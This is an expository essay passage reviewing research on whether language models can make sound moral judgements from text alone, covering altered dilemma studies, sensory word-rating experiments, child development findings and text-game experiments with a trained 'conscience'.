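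Llama and Centaur did a little better. After correction for the number of comparisons, their correlations between the two versions did not differ significantly from people's 0.54. But a further test showed that the changes affected their ratings differently from people's. Centaur's ratings were hardly closer to people's than those of the Llama model it came from, so adding more human answers may not fix the problem.

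Some of the new versions barely have a right answer. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. People's ratings averaged close to zero but varied widely, so a model that disagreed with the average was not obviously making a moral mistake. It is also often sensible to read past an odd word. People often make typing errors, and a model that has learned to predict their writing has had a lot of practice at guessing what they meant. However, "mosquito" is an unlikely typing error for "neighbour", and the instructions had warned against reading the cases this way.

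### Answering the famous version

Medical ethics has its own well-known cases, and much of the writing about them gives the usual answer. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and two co-authors changed some of these cases to remove the dilemma. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of them work, they tested several commercially available models.

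One case concerns religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed it to say that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, even though the parents no longer refused.

The researchers also altered a riddle from the 1970s. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to consider because they picture a man. In the altered version, the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

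Mount Sinai does not name the models or give error rates, so these examples show that the mistake happens but not how often. Co-author Eyal Klang attributes the mistake to a tendency to default to the most familiar answer.

Pretraining could easily produce that tendency. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 passages about religious parents and a child's transfusion describe a refusal, and one describes consent. A model that always gave the usual continuation a probability of 0.999 would have an average penalty of only 0.008, so taking account of whether the parents had consented could lower the penalty by at most that much. In the earlier example of the surgeon and the grateful or litigious family, taking account of consent and necessity lowered it by 0.22, nearly 30 times as much. A model can learn what "consented" means from countless other passages, but it gets very little training in changing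 its prediction about this particular story when the parents consent.

### How far a verdict should move

Most changes to a case make an act somewhat more or less justified without reversing the verdict. To study these, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a collection of dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". For example, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then varied one thing at a time:

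- **Outcomes:** killing the leader could also prevent further crimes by the gang.
- **Emotion:** the hostages scream and plead for help on a recording.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are your family.

They adapted 302 dilemmas from an earlier collection, had GPT-4o draft the variations and checked them by hand, which left 585 variations. Their measure is the contextual preference shift, or CPS:

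CPS = p(breaking the rule in the changed case) − p(breaking the rule in the original case).

To estimate each probability, the researchers asked a model about the case 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the two actions, and ten repetitions of each combination. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader 18 times out of 60 when the hostages are strangers, and 27 times when they are its user's family. The probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, so the CPS is 0.15. The model still refuses more often than it agrees, so its preferred action has not changed. A model that went from 29 to 31 would have changed its preferred action with a CPS of only 0.03, so the researchers counted reversals separately.

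In November 2025, they tested 22 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, and most average shifts were between 5 and 15 points. Models that were strict about the original cases moved about as far as the more permissive ones. For the main tests, they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. Switching it on for GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B changed five of their six average shifts by less than 1.5 points. The exception was Qwen's shift in response to outcomes, which fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

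Most models moved furthest when the variation spelled out good outcomes. The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who moved furthest when the person in danger was someone close to them:

| Variation | Average human shift | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |
| Emotion | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| Outcomes | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |

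The intervals overlap so much that another sample of people might easily produce a different order. The participants were mostly Europeans under 35, and they were told to go with their gut feeling, an instruction that members of a hospital ethics committee would not normally get. Sauter and Schirmer point out that the instruction may have reduced the effect of outcomes, which people tend to weigh more deliberately.

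How often a model agreed with people about the original cases was a poor predictor of whether its verdicts changed as theirs did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority, or with an even split, in 65 percent of the original cases, the highest share of any model. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed in only 35 percent. But when the researchers added emotional detail to the dilemmas, OpenHermes better matched which ones people reacted to most strongly. Its correlation with people's reactions was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for GPT-5.1.

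These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 dilemmas. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.45 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only six of the study's 66 correlations are that high. The study could therefore have missed a real connection between the two kinds of agreement. It is safer to conclude that a good score on fixed cases does not guarantee a humanlike response when the cases change.

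There is also reason to doubt that a model's verdicts should change as people's do. Hostages are presumably terrified even if nobody describes their screams, so a careful judge might give the same verdict with and without the recording. Preventing further crimes is a better reason to reconsider, but a careful judge may already have thought of it. Philosophers disagree about how much more a person may do to save their own family than to save strangers. Contextual MoralChoice therefore measures whether a model's verdicts change and whether people's verdicts change with them, but not whether either change is justified.

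The models' sensitivity to changes varied between dilemmas. When Sauter and Schirmer added a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety to a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models reversed their answers. But most models did not respond to added descriptions of agony in cases about assisted death, although people did. When a scenario included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's judgements a great deal but hardly affected the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training explains the models' responses in the assisted death cases, and that training to follow instructions explains them in the cases with orders.

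Models sometimes respond to the details of a case much as people do. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a dilemma about an intensive care unit. People and models both rejected doing nothing and gave low ratings to using someone's organs to save several others, although the models were more rule-bound about using the organs. The models were more favourable to moving badly injured patients into the unit, so they were not simply applying a rule against interfering or choosing whatever saved the most lives.

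### Changes that should make no difference

A good judge also ignores morally irrelevant changes. In the interview with UAB Reporter, Joshua May says that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week on which someone lies makes no moral difference. Haas and colleagues propose tests in which researchers can substitute many such details, some relevant and some not, into the same question.

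Relevant and irrelevant changes need testing together because a model can pass either test alone for a bad reason. A model that rates all lying as wrong will correctly give the same verdict when only the day of the week changes, and a model that becomes more lenient whenever a sentence is added will correctly excuse a lie about a surprise party. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their study has no morally irrelevant variations for comparison, so they cannot tell how much of a 10-point shift comes from the reason given and how much from the added text.

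This is a concern because models react to irrelevant changes. Oh and Demberg found that trivial differences in formatting could alter models' moral judgements. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models answered the same question substantially differently, and sometimes gave opposite answers, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply. In 2022, Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. A model may therefore react to the layout of a question but ignore a difference that matters, such as that between "shaming" and "shaving".

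In one of the unfamiliar cases that Haas and colleagues propose, a man cannot have children, so his father donates sperm for artificial insemination. The man will bring up a child who is genetically his half-brother. People may worry about this, for example about what to tell the child, but nobody has slept with a relative, and the donor is not related to the mother by blood. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would probably be responding to the words "father", "son" and "sperm" appearing together, not to anything that makes incest wrong.

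The earlier experiment by Nunes and colleagues with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed that asking a model which considerations matter in its moral judgements is not a reliable substitute for testing its verdicts.

### Finding the facts that matter

Nearly all these tests present cases with the morally relevant features already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues found this in almost all of the 69 papers they reviewed, which evaluated the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. By their count, only one paper gave models unfiltered information to sort through, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

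Kilov and colleagues explain how writers point out the relevant features of a case, often without meaning to. They leave out irrelevant background, choose words such as "steal" that signal a moral problem, and finish by asking what someone should do. Readers also assume that any detail a writer mentions matters. For example, "A nurse stole morphine from a dying patient. Should her friend report her?" leaves the reader little to work out. The friend might only have noticed, during a busy shift, that a patient was in more pain than his chart suggested and that the nurse had offered to do the drugs round again.

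The researchers tested how much this help matters in two experiments with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In the first, the models and some ordinary people responded to 12 cases from published collections. They had to identify the morally relevant features, say how important each one was and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they wanted. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

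The second experiment used 12 cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from these cases and deliberately included irrelevant details. They also added responses by professional philosophers, and 586 new judges made the comparisons.

To turn the judges' choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. It gives each competitor a strength, β, and estimates the chance that A beats B as

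P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB)).

The researchers set the strength of the ordinary people's responses at zero. Claude's strength at identifying relevant features was 0.14 in the published cases and −0.35 in the new ones, so judges would have preferred its response to a person's about 53 percent of the time in the published cases and 41 percent in the new ones. The same conversion for the other models gives these results:

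| Model | Preferred to a person, published cases | Preferred to a person, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. In the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. The models were about as good as people at giving reasons for the features they had found and at reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than people at identifying what further information was needed, even though it was worse at finding the relevant features already in the case.

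The fall in performance is not enormous, and the experiments cannot identify its cause. The new cases were less likely to be in the models' training data, used plainer language and contained more clutter, and any of these differences could have made them harder. The researchers also compared the models with the best of several human responses, which they selected themselves. This is a higher standard than a typical person's response, but both experiments used it, so it cannot easily explain the fall.

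The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the tasks. Perhaps training in ethics does not help people spot what matters in everyday situations, which would be consistent with the Dreyfus brothers' views. Or perhaps the judges could not recognise better answers, in which case they may have misjudged the models too. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the judges.

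Even so, the result is consistent with the earlier concern that a model may be better at interpreting a patient's glance than at noticing it. A cluttered text is also far simpler than a hospital ward.

### What the errors prove

Schröder and colleagues attribute the errors they found to the way models learn. They argue that a system trained on text should be expected to give similar responses to similar strings of words, even if the meanings differ. Someone who thinks that moral concepts need experience can take the argument further:

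1. Models often repeat a familiar verdict when a small change to the wording makes it wrong.
2. A learner that understood what the words were about would notice the change.
3. So the models do not understand what the words are about.
4. They do not understand because their words have no connection to the world except through other words.

The second step does not hold for people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists have studied this mistake since 1981. The people who make it have seen animals and boats, but they miss the change because the question still looks familiar when one word is replaced by a similar one.

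Participants in Schröder and colleagues' own experiment seem to have made the same sort of mistake. In one original scenario, somebody helps a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection, and in the new version, somebody helps him *into* the intersection. People still gave the new version an average rating of 1.8, which is clearly favourable. Some may have assumed he wanted to cross, but others presumably did not notice anything wrong. Participants also rated driving a second out of one's way to collect a friend almost as highly as driving an hour.

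The surgeon riddle is an imperfect example of a weakness that people and models share. People get the original wrong because it never says who the surgeon is and they assume a man. The models got an altered version wrong even though it stated the answer, which few people would probably do. People in Schröder and colleagues' experiment also changed their ratings about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini did. People sometimes miss changes too, so missing one does not prove that a model lacks grounding, but this does not explain why some models miss so many.

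It is also hard to explain which changes models miss by their lack of sensory experience. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to lashing a pony with a whip and lashing it with a blade of grass, a mistake that experience of touching grass could have corrected. But it made an equally bad mistake about the rightfully convicted prisoners, and people don't learn the difference between "rightfully" and "wrongfully" by touch. Models make similar mistakes outside ethics. Hu and colleagues found that models ignored a statement that a container was transparent when predicting what a character would believe was inside it. A tendency to let a familiar pattern outweigh an unusual detail would explain all these errors.

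Harnad could reply that this is what one should expect, since on his account none of a language model's words are grounded, whether "grass" or "rightfully". But with the same ungrounded words, all four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, and Llama changed its ratings nearly three times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If anything, that difference counts against the experience view, because GPT-4o-mini can interpret images and Llama 3.1 works only with text. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that images are useless, but it suggests that something besides grounding affects how much a model's ratings change when the scenario changes.

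Post-training may affect how closely shifts in a model's verdicts match shifts in people's. Three of the models that Sauter and Schirmer tested came from the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B, and differed only in their post-training. When the researchers added emotional detail to the dilemmas, the correlations between these models' shifts and people's were −0.01, 0.22 and 0.61. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, since there were only 20 dilemmas, but a lack of experience cannot explain it because all three models lacked experience.

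Sauter and Schirmer also adjusted the sensitivity of Llama 3.1 8B directly. They measured how each kind of variation changed the model's internal activity, then added or subtracted that change. Adding it made the model react more strongly to the variation, and subtracting enough of it cancelled the reaction, with a drop of one to three percentage points on other tests. The model therefore had some internal record of the outcomes, emotions and relationships in a case, separate from how strongly it acted on them. But strengthening its response to family ties in every case would not make it better at judging when they matter.

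The errors are much better evidence about particular models than about learning from text. If a model condemns a marathon runner for trying to win, its verdict is not based on the morally relevant features of that case, even if it does well on the original version. By May's definition, it lacks moral competence there. But one text-trained model's failure cannot show that every such model must fail. A success would be more informative than a failure, as long as the case was new and the model had learned from text alone.

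The dates of the models matter for the same reason. Schröder and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and 2025, Kilov and colleagues' newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and even Sauter and Schirmer's newest came out that autumn. If later models stop making these errors after training on more text and more practice at reasoning in words, a lack of experience was probably not the cause. To find out, researchers would need to write new alterations, because the shaved elder and the elderly mosquito are now online with people's ratings beside them, and a new model may have memorized them. They would also need to separate the effect of text from that of the model's other training.

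## Whether experience adds anything that text lacks

Researchers can find out whether experience would have prevented a model's mistake about a beard or a prisoner only by comparing learners that have had some kind of experience with similar learners that have not. The closest comparisons so far concern the meanings of ordinary words, and few involve right and wrong. They are still useful, because people who think experience is necessary for learning moral concepts usually think it is necessary first for learning words like "pain" and "hit".

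### What images add

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words for general qualities, such as how exciting a thing is and how good or bad it is (its valence). In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts. Someone rating "flower" would say how much they experience flowers by smell and by moving their torso.

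The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions. At first the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from text and images.

People do not agree perfectly about such ratings, so the researchers compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. They did this for each model and each quality:

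| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six successes in the last two rows. But every model did well on valence, and GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.90.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether images explained the newer models' advantage. In people's ratings, some qualities, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, are closely correlated with sight, while others, such as taste, are almost unrelated to it. The more closely a quality was correlated with sight, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 qualities, but only 26 percent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

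However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. On taste, the gap from human ratings was 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and only 0.05 for GPT-4, although photographs do not record taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They mention this as a sign that recent models still have trouble with the senses, but it equally suggests that a good enough text model can achieve what they attribute to images. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that images helped but ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If people have described most of what they see, a model has less to gain from training on images.

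Results from 2026 make the benefit of images look more doubtful. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns for how closely they relate to each of 14 things, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. Several of the newest models agreed closely with people about the senses, with correlations above 0.8. The study also happened to include two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in versions with and without training on images:

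| Model | Trained on images | Sensory ratings | Internal ratings, including morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Yes | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The versions trained without images agreed better with people about the senses, and the internal ratings were almost the same. The versions also differ in their other training, so images may not have caused the lower scores. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs training on images to identify which things people experience by sight.

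Models still did poorly on the one rating of movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with people was only 0.12 and larger models were not consistently better. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe how they move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Disagreement among people may also contribute. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), which collected ratings of this kind, a typical participant's ratings had a correlation of about 0.64 with everyone else's for the senses, but only about 0.47 for actions.

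### Learning about smell from numbers

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, which can interpret images, to rate how strongly people experience things by sight. The model's ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation rose above 0.8 for seven of the 11 senses and kinds of action. They also checked which words the model represented as similar. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Agreement with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When they fine-tuned the model on Dutch ratings instead, agreement about English words still rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for actions also improved.

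These results are not about text alone, since people supplied the ratings, but the model received only words and digits. Either it learned something about sensory experience from the ratings, or it already had most of the information and learned how to express it on a scale from 0 to 5. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on multiple-choice questions about the senses, and it did no better than the original on five of the 11 ratings. This gives some support to the second explanation, because if the training had given the model a general understanding of smell and touch, it should have helped whatever the format of the question.

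Most of these experiments test single words, which further limits what they can show about moral judgement. Trott and Bergen had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each and found that the ratings depended on the sentence. People experience a wooden table by touch much more than a table of data. The word "cut" must likewise describe different experiences in a knife attack and in surgery under anaesthetic. A model could rate "cut" on its own just as people do and still judge both cases badly.

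### Which side harm and fairness fall on

Harm seems to fall on both sides of the division that Xu and colleagues drew. Every model did well at rating valence, which is how good or bad a thing is. Results were mixed for interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, which includes pain. GPT-4's ratings were about as close to people's as people's were to each other's, but the gap was 1.84 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and around four for Gemini, which had learned from images. So a model may correctly rate nausea as bad but misjudge how much people feel it in their bodies. Even perfect ratings would not show whether three months of nausea is worse than permanently numb hands.

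*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) explains that researchers who think concepts depend on experience now hold that abstract concepts such as justice may draw on emotions, bodily feelings and social life as well as on sight and touch. On this account, someone's concept of unfairness would depend partly on having been angry at being cheated, so a model trained only on text could lack part of the concept even though unfairness cannot be seen or touched. These researchers also increasingly accept that language supports such concepts, and most now favour a hybrid view, in which people use both language and experience and rely on whichever suits the task. The hybrid view is probably correct about people, but it is harder to use as an argument against language models because it leaves open how much a learner could do with language alone.

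Chlapanis and colleagues found a difference between models and people that might matter here. They asked models for four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns, a task people had already done. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For "justice", a person might think of a courtroom or of being furious with a referee, while a model might give "law" and "equality".

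Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings. The highest correlation between any model and people, averaged over the four kinds of response, was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. But on the rating task, where the researchers named the quality to be rated, the highest average correlation was 0.76. The paper estimates the highest score any model could get as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models are either fairly close to people or practically level with them. When the researchers amplified a pattern associated with feelings inside a small Gemma model, the model listed more feelings.

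So the models had information about feelings that they did not bring up unprompted. Similarly, some models had trouble finding what mattered in Kilov and colleagues' cluttered cases. Both results could be explained by a lack of feeling, or by post-training, which rewards chatbots for answers that read like an encyclopaedia. Listing what "justice" brings to mind is also not a test of being just, since many good judges would probably begin with "law" rather than a feeling.

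### People born without sight, or without pain

People blind from birth offer a different comparison, because they learn about colour mainly from what others tell them. John Locke thought they could learn facts about colours but never understand colour itself.

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but understood very well how colour works. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to have the same colour, but not two cars. They could explain that a stop sign needs a particular colour to be recognisable and that a car does not. They also made much the same predictions as sighted people about objects that the researchers had invented. They had learned these explanations from conversation better than they had learned the colours of particular objects.

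This is encouraging for the text view, because moral judgement depends more on explanations than on isolated facts. Someone who knows why consent matters can apply it to an operation that nobody has performed before. However, the blind participants had bodies, which makes the result less encouraging. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, who studied a blind girl called Kelli in the 1980s, found that she had given the word "look" her own meaning. She tapped an object when her mother told her to touch it but not look at it, and explored it all over with her hands when she was allowed to look. Kelli could make sense of what people said about looking partly because she could examine things by touch, which a language model cannot do.

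The nearest equivalent for harm is a rare condition in which people are born unable to feel physical pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer compared 12 such patients with other people. The patients' estimates of how much an event would hurt were mostly normal when the event was described in words. They could also recognise pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which nobody's face or voice showed any pain, they tended to underestimate the pain, especially if they scored low on an empathy questionnaire.

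That pattern fits the division between judging a described case and noticing what matters in a scene. The patients had learned from other people which events hurt and roughly how much. This knowledge was enough when a description prompted them, but worked less well when they had to infer the pain themselves. The study had only twelve patients, however, and all of them had presumably been sad, frightened or sick, so it does not show what somebody who had never felt anything would do.

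### How children learn that hitting is wrong

Most children can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, the distinction on which Blair tested psychopaths, before they can read. Judith Smetana showed this in 1981 with children aged about two and a half to five. The children may not have learned it from instruction, since adults forbid both hitting and sitting in the wrong place.

Elliot Turiel argues that children learn to tell moral rules from conventions by seeing what happens when each is broken. If a boy hits a girl, she cries, and he knows how it feels because he has been hit himself. If he eats with his fingers, nothing happens until an adult objects. In 1978, Turiel and Larry Nucci reported observations in nursery schools that fit this account. Both children and adults reacted when one child hurt another or took a toy, but when a child broke a convention, the reaction came almost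 always from adults.

Quarrels also seem to help. Judy Dunn watched young siblings at home in England and found that by the age of three they were giving reasons in the kinds of dispute that had most upset them at 18 months. A child who wants her tricycle back has a strong motive to find out which reasons work, and an opponent who will tell her when one doesn't. Pretraining doesn't provide this kind of feedback, though a chatbot gets something a little like it from human ratings.

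But in all these episodes children also hear people talk. The girl who cries says "You hurt me", and an adult asks the boy how he would like it. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues asked mothers to record how they responded when their toddlers upset somebody. Toddlers were more likely to comfort people and make amends if their mothers explained, with some feeling, what the toddler had done to the other child. Flat prohibitions showed no such association. The explanations may have taught the toddlers to behave this way, or kinder toddlers may be easier to explain things to.

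Experience without enough language can also delay children's understanding of other people. Deaf children with hearing parents often have playmates, siblings and quarrels, but may have nobody at home who signs fluently. In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found that many such children were years late in understanding that a person can act on a false belief, so their social experience had not made up for the missing conversation. Deaf children who grow up with fluent signers do not have this delay. The delay matters for judging harm because someone who cannot work out what the culprit believed will struggle to tell an accident from an attack.

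Once children have a basic idea of harm, they can extend it by listening. Philip Zelazo, Charles Helwig and Anna Lau told children about strange animals that enjoy being hit and suffer when stroked. Even many three-year-olds judged the acts by the pain or pleasure they caused rather than by what hitting usually does. GPT-4o-mini failed to handle this sort of change when a neighbour was replaced with a mosquito. The children learned about the animals from a story, but they already knew from their own lives what being hurt is like, so the experiment cannot show which of the two they needed.

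The distinction between morals and conventions is also less clear than these studies suggest. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that many adults excused certain harms, such as flogging a sailor, if an authority allowed them or if they happened in an earlier period. A learner that had mastered the distinction as young children draw it would still have a lot to learn, and could probably learn much of it from books.

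### Acting in text games

Machines can also have a limited kind of experience by acting and receiving a result. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s to study whether a program could act decently. The player reads a description, types a command such as "take watch", and reads what happens. Together, the games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects to pick up, break or steal.

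The researchers spent six months going through the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. They rated harms to others from one to three, with trespassing at one, theft at two and killing at three. A failed attempt usually rates one degree lower. The labels record pro tanto harm, meaning harm considered apart from any justification for it. This keeps the labelling manageable but leaves out whether the act was wrong overall. If a player killed somebody to save a village, the act would still be labelled as a killing.

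The games' own scores were a poor moral guide. In one game, the player gains three points for slowly crushing a lizard. In others, helping a man with a chest earns nothing, and torturing a princess loses the player ten points, the same as searching through some leaves. In expert solutions to the games, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. A program that learned about harm only from these scores would learn that crushing the lizard is good and that torturing the princess is no worse than searching through the leaves.

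Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave the program an artificial conscience. It worked roughly like this:

1. The program estimates how many points each possible command will eventually earn. Call this estimate Q.
2. A language model that the researchers had trained on ETHICS, the collection of human moral verdicts, estimates how likely each command is to be immoral.
3. If that estimate is above a threshold, the software subtracts a large penalty, γ, from Q.
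4. The program chooses among the commands using the adjusted scores.

Suppose Q is 3 for stealing a watch and 2 for leaving the room, and the penalty γ is 10. The value of stealing drops to −7, so the program leaves the room. The researchers report that the conscience substantially reduced immoral behaviour while the program made similar progress in the games.

This shows that a system can use moral knowledge from text to guide its actions without having a body or having suffered the consequences, but not that acting improved that knowledge. The conscience was trained on people's verdicts before play began, and playing taught the program only how to score. MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, raised a similar concern because programs that pursued points faced some conflict between winning and behaving well.

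M³oralBench, which Bei Yan and colleagues released in 2024, tests how models judge short moral scenarios illustrated by an image generator. A test like this can show whether a model recognises cruelty in a picture, but not whether training on images improved its moral judgement, because the model might turn the picture into words and then rely entirely on what it learned from text.

### The missing experiment

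In 2023, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested whether images help small language models learn word meanings by training matched models with and without them. Images helped, but almost only when the models had very little text, and additional text sometimes cancelled the benefit. This suggests that experience helps explain how children learn so much from so few words. It gives less reason to think that a model trained on a large amount of text is missing much.

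None of the studies above does the same for moral judgement. A reasonable version of the experiment would start with one pretrained model and make three copies:

- The first copy continues to train on ordinary text.
- The second trains on videos of people helping, hurting and arguing with one another, or acts among simulated people and sees how they respond.
- The third trains on written descriptions of everything that the second one saw or did.

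The third copy matters because scenes of quarrels contain information about quarrels even when they are described in text. If the second copy did better than the first but not the third, the improvement would have come from information that text could also supply. If it did better than both, perception or action would have added something that the descriptions left out.

The researchers would then give all three copies cases of harm and unfairness written after training, including some with changes that should alter the verdict and some with changes that should not. They would need to avoid human ratings, or use the same ones for every copy. They would also need far more cases than the one or two dozen used in several of the experiments on changed dilemmas. If one copy judged 80 percent of cases correctly and another 83 percent, they would need about 2,600 cases for a good chance of detecting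 the difference, though fewer if the copies tended to misjudge the same ones.

It would be sensible to report cases about pain separately from cases about fairness. The evidence from word ratings and from people who cannot feel pain suggests that any benefit from experience should be greater for judging how badly something hurts than for judging who deserves a kidney. The benefit should also be greater when the model has to identify the harm in a scene than when someone has already described it.

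Someone who thinks that moral judgement depends on feeling could have some grounds for rejecting a finding that images and simulated experience add nothing to text. A camera and a simulated playground would let a model watch people being hurt, but the model itself would still have nothing to lose. Engineers know how to add images to a model's training, but not how to make the model care about what it sees, or how they would tell if it did.
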